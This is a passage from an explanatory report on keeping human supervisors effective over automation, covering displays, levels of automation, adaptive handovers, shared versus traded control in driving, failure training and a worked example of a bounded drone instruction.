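These qualities mainly address the out-of-the-loop problem, a supervisor's slowness to notice and fix a failure. In one example, an airliner's autopilot quietly compensated for a fuel imbalance until it reached the limit of its authority. An observable autopilot would have shown how far it was holding the controls to one side. A predictable one would also have shown that it would reach its limit in, say, 12 minutes. With a directable one, the pilot could also have taken over the steering early and kept the autopilot's help with the rest of the flight.

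O'Hara and Higgins describe a test of a display with all three qualities, built for a helicopter pilot's software assistant. It showed the software's estimates of the current mission and of each pilot's most important task, along with what the software was working on. The crew could correct any of these. Four two-person crews flew realistic simulated missions, using the display in half of them. They found it useful and rated their workload lower with it, but they didn't think they performed better. The ratings of eight pilots are encouraging but can't show that the display made flying safer.

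The benefit of an easier interface may appear only when something unexpected happens. In a 2012 experiment by Kathleen Mosier and colleagues, professional pilots used an easy or a clumsy interface to a flight computer. The choice of interface didn't affect their situation awareness in routine flying, but the clumsy one reduced it when they had to do an unplanned task. A company that tested both only in routine flying might therefore choose the worse one.

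### Leaving part of the work to the person

Intermediate automation helps with a task but leaves part of it for people to do. This keeps them more involved than a display does, since a display doesn't make anyone think through a decision. The approach addresses both passive monitoring and the loss of practice.

In 2001, Bernd Lorenz and colleagues had students manage a simulated life-support system with software that failed in 10% of trials. At the lowest level of automation, the software guided the student in finding a fault. At the middle level, it diagnosed the fault and recommended a response, and at the highest it also acted unless the student objected within 45 seconds. When the software failed, students who had received only guidance coped more consistently. Performance suffered at both higher levels, so students needed to have worked on the diagnosis themselves, not just kept control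 of the final action.

A 2008 experiment by Dietrich Manzey and colleagues found that students followed wrong advice in about half of the cases where they could have, at every level of automation. They still did better with any automation than without it, and better still with more, though the highest level showed some signs of eroding their manual skills. Intermediate automation may therefore help people take over when a machine stops, but this experiment gives little reason to expect it to keep them from following wrong advice.

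The drawback of a lower level of automation is that the operator does work the machine could have done. Suppose a higher level saves an operator six minutes an hour and fails once every 200 hours. It saves 20 hours of work between failures, so it is worth having only if those hours are worth more than the harm done by recovering more slowly from each failure. A pilot near the ground shouldn't accept that trade, but a clerk who can redo a batch of invoices probably would.

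Another way to keep people thinking is to have the machine criticise their decisions instead of proposing its own. A doctor might write a prescription, and the software would comment only if it found an allergy or a dangerous combination of drugs. Because the doctor has already reasoned through the case, they have their own judgement to weigh against a wrong comment. In their guide, McDermott and colleagues require systems to let people and machines criticise each other's procedures, but they present this as a rule, not an experimental result.

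An aid of this kind saves almost no work, because the person still has to make every decision. False criticisms take time to dismiss, and a doctor might wrongly treat a lack of criticism as approval. It also can't help someone who has no idea where to start. Code reviewers can easily approximate this approach by writing down their own main concerns before they open the AI's comments.

### Automation that adapts to workload

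Fixed automation can give too much help on a quiet day and too little on a busy one. Adaptive automation changes the machine's share of the work as the work goes on. It might take over a task when an air traffic controller becomes overloaded and return it when traffic eases, so the controller gets help but stays in practice.

O'Hara and Higgins found that adaptive automation generally improved task performance, while the results for situation awareness were mixed. Workload tended to be lower than in manual work but higher than with fixed automation, since operators also had to keep track of changes in the automation. Most of the studies used simplified simulations and people with little training, so the results may not carry over to a nuclear control room.

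The review found only one experiment that specifically tested whether adaptive automation helps people deal with failures. In 1996, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy had non-professionals fly a simulation in which automation monitored the engines. Some participants periodically had to take over the monitoring, and afterwards they were about 66% better at detecting automation failures. However, the handovers followed a schedule, so the benefit may have come from manual practice rather than from matching the automation to workload. If so, a much simpler system might work just as well.

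Deciding when to change the level of automation is difficult. Operators generally preferred to make the change themselves, but this adds a task when they are already busy. A system that waits for performance to drop helps only after something has gone wrong. Heart or brain signals might give earlier warning, but they can change quickly, movement interferes with them, and it is unclear whether they would work in a real control room.

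If the signal hovers around the threshold, the automation could also keep switching on and off. One solution is to use two thresholds. For example, the machine could take over a task when estimated workload rises above 80 and return it only when workload falls below 60. O'Hara and Higgins found no good evidence on how long each setting should last. Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment with switches every 15, 30 or 60 seconds, in which shorter cycles improved performance but made people work harder.

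Delegated work may be easier to supervise when control returns to the person at predictable times than when the timing adapts to their attention. In a 2014 driving simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers controlled the car better after handovers at fixed intervals than after handovers triggered by how long they had looked away from the road.

### Sharing control or trading it

All of these handovers are traded control, in which the person and the machine do the same task at different times. In shared control, they do it together. A car with haptic shared control applies gentle forces to the steering wheel, so the driver can feel which way the system is steering and push back without switching it off.

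*Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) presents a debate over whether drivers should share control with the automation or hand it over. David Abbink argues that drivers should share control for as long as they are responsible for the car's mistakes, because with their hands on a moving wheel they stay in practice and can feel the automation's limits. He cites a simulator experiment in which the automation failed without warning just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control stayed on the road, while all those who had handed it over drove off.

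Joost de Winter replies that such failures are rare and that shared control adds little to ordinary driving. In one simulator study, drivers on a narrow road averaged 7.4 centimetres from the centre of the lane with shared control and 8.7 centimetres without it. With shared control they also drove faster, at 113 kilometres an hour instead of 106, which could easily outweigh the benefit of being 1.3 centimetres closer to the centre. When the driver steers differently from the system, the wheel pushes against the driver, who may find this annoying enough to turn the system off.

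De Winter thinks machines should have control wherever they can do better than people, because people cause too many crashes. He uses results from a simulator study in which a car had to steer around a pedestrian in an emergency. He assumes the automation steers correctly in 99% of 1,000 emergencies and into oncoming traffic in the other 1%. He calculates 10 collisions if the automation has sole control, 55 if it shares control and guides the driver strongly, and 228 if it shares control and guides the driver weakly.

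This is a good argument for letting a car act alone in an emergency, but it hardly applies to the rest of the journey. The calculation leaves out the chance that the automation swerves when there is no emergency, and ordinary driving gives it far more opportunities to do so. Abbink had excluded emergency systems from his case because they act faster than drivers can. De Winter considers that unfair, but the distinction seems reasonable, since nobody has to supervise a system that acts only in the last second.

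Sebastiaan Petermeijer accuses both of choosing evidence that suits them. He proposes traded control for simple surroundings, where the car can give plenty of notice, and shared control for moderately complex ones, where trouble can arise suddenly. He would leave the driving to the driver in the most complex surroundings, such as a crowded city centre. Mercedes-Benz's 2021 system fits this scheme. It let drivers read the news only on certain motorway sections, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and gave them 10 seconds' notice before they had to take over.

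The proposal is sensible, but Petermeijer's graph of how performance falls with complexity is hypothetical, and few experiments have compared the two arrangements directly. He concedes there is little evidence for one of Abbink's main claims. A driver's hands could stay on the wheel while their mind wanders.

### Training that includes failures

People who have only seen a machine work well may trust it too much and not know what to do when it fails. O'Hara and Higgins say simulator training that includes failures helps operators deal with them. They want operators to learn why the automation might fail, how a failure would appear on their displays, how to recover and how each person's job would change.

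Training is less likely to keep attention from declining during a long watch. Cabrall and colleagues point out that many of the people whose attention declined in early experiments were young, motivated and highly trained. They also cite a 1991 study in which practice reduced the decline but helped older people less. Airlines can require pilots to attend regular simulator sessions, but most drivers would probably never attend one.

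The hospital pharmacy could also plant failures in normal work by secretly adding 10 marked, wrongly filled boxes to each shift of 1,000. The technician would see faults twice as often, and the pharmacy would learn what share the technician catches. But staff would have to remove every marked box before it reached a patient, and a technician who felt tricked might resent the job.

### Rewriting an instruction to a drone

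Suppose the flight manager tells the survey drone to "photograph the flooded valley, keep away from crowds and power lines, and call if there's a problem". The drone would have to guess what counts as a crowd, how far away is far enough, and which problems require a call. The table uses invented numbers to show a version that is easier to supervise.

| Part | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Goal | Photograph every building in the six marked villages clearly enough to show the water level, starting with the hospital |
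| Place | Stay inside the marked area, below 90 metres and at least 150 metres from mapped power lines |
| People | Treat five or more people within 20 metres of each other as a crowd, and stay 50 metres away |
| Time, battery and wind | Be home by 18:00; turn back at 40% battery or if the wind passes 10 metres per second |
| Report but continue | Battery at 50%, wind above 8 metres per second, or a village finished |
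| Hover and ask | A building is out of reach without breaking a limit, a power line is missing from the map, or it is unclear whether people form a crowd |
| If nobody answers | After two minutes, skip that building and continue within the limits |
| Takeover | If two position readings differ by more than 10 metres, hover and call the operator, who has 30 seconds to take over; otherwise land, avoiding anyone on camera |

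This delegates the choice of route within specific boundaries, as the 2016 definition requires, and also specifies when that authority ends. Most questions aren't urgent because the drone can wait safely. The position fault is more urgent because a drone that doesn't know where it is may drift while it waits.

The takeover time determines how far the drone must stay from the power lines. If the drone could drift at 2 metres per second, it would move 60 metres while waiting 30 seconds for the operator and another 60 during a 30-second descent. Adding the initial error of 10 metres makes 130, so a clearance of 150 metres is enough. If the operator needed a minute to take over, the total would rise to 190 metres, and the manager would have to widen the clearance or have someone watch more closely.

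According to de Winter and colleagues, researchers typically discuss times of up to 30 seconds for drivers to return from another activity. Flying a drone is a different job, so the company should time its own operators by interrupting them at random during normal work. It should then set a limit that they meet in nearly every trial, because half of them might miss a limit based on the average.

The new instruction has drawbacks. Some buildings will be too close to a power line, so the operator will have to fly those parts by hand. The instruction also takes much longer to write than the original sentence, although the manager can save it as a named plan and change only the map and times for the next valley. It doesn't cover what the drone should do if a family waves for help from a roof, so the manager should add a general instruction to ask about anything that looks like an emergency.

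### When the remedies conflict

Feedback can become a burden. An operator can easily follow the drone's two reports an hour, but 20 such drones would together send a message every 90 seconds on average. If nearly all the messages were routine, the operator might start dismissing them unread, as people do with approval requests.

Filtering messages helps, but the operator then knows less. In a 2012 experiment that O'Hara and Higgins describe, people did several military tasks while receiving about three to eight messages a minute. When sensors indicated a high workload, software let only urgent messages interrupt and sent the rest as text. People did better on the priority tasks but were less aware of the lower-priority one. Filtering this way is worthwhile only if the software can recognise which messages are urgent.

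Keeping people more involved also reduces how much they can supervise. If each drone needs 10 minutes of attention an hour, one operator can supervise at most six. If approving every route raises that to 20 minutes, the limit falls to three. The company might still want operators to approve every route when drones fly over a crowded town, but it would need twice as many operators.

Adaptive automation can relieve a busy operator but later surprise them. For example, the software might take over choosing a drone's route while the operator is dealing with another drone, then hand the task back when things calm down. If the operator doesn't notice the handover, nobody is choosing the route. A prominent signal would make this less likely, but it would be one more thing to watch. Asking the operator to confirm each handover would be safer, but confirming takes effort, and the operator may be too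 busy to do it.
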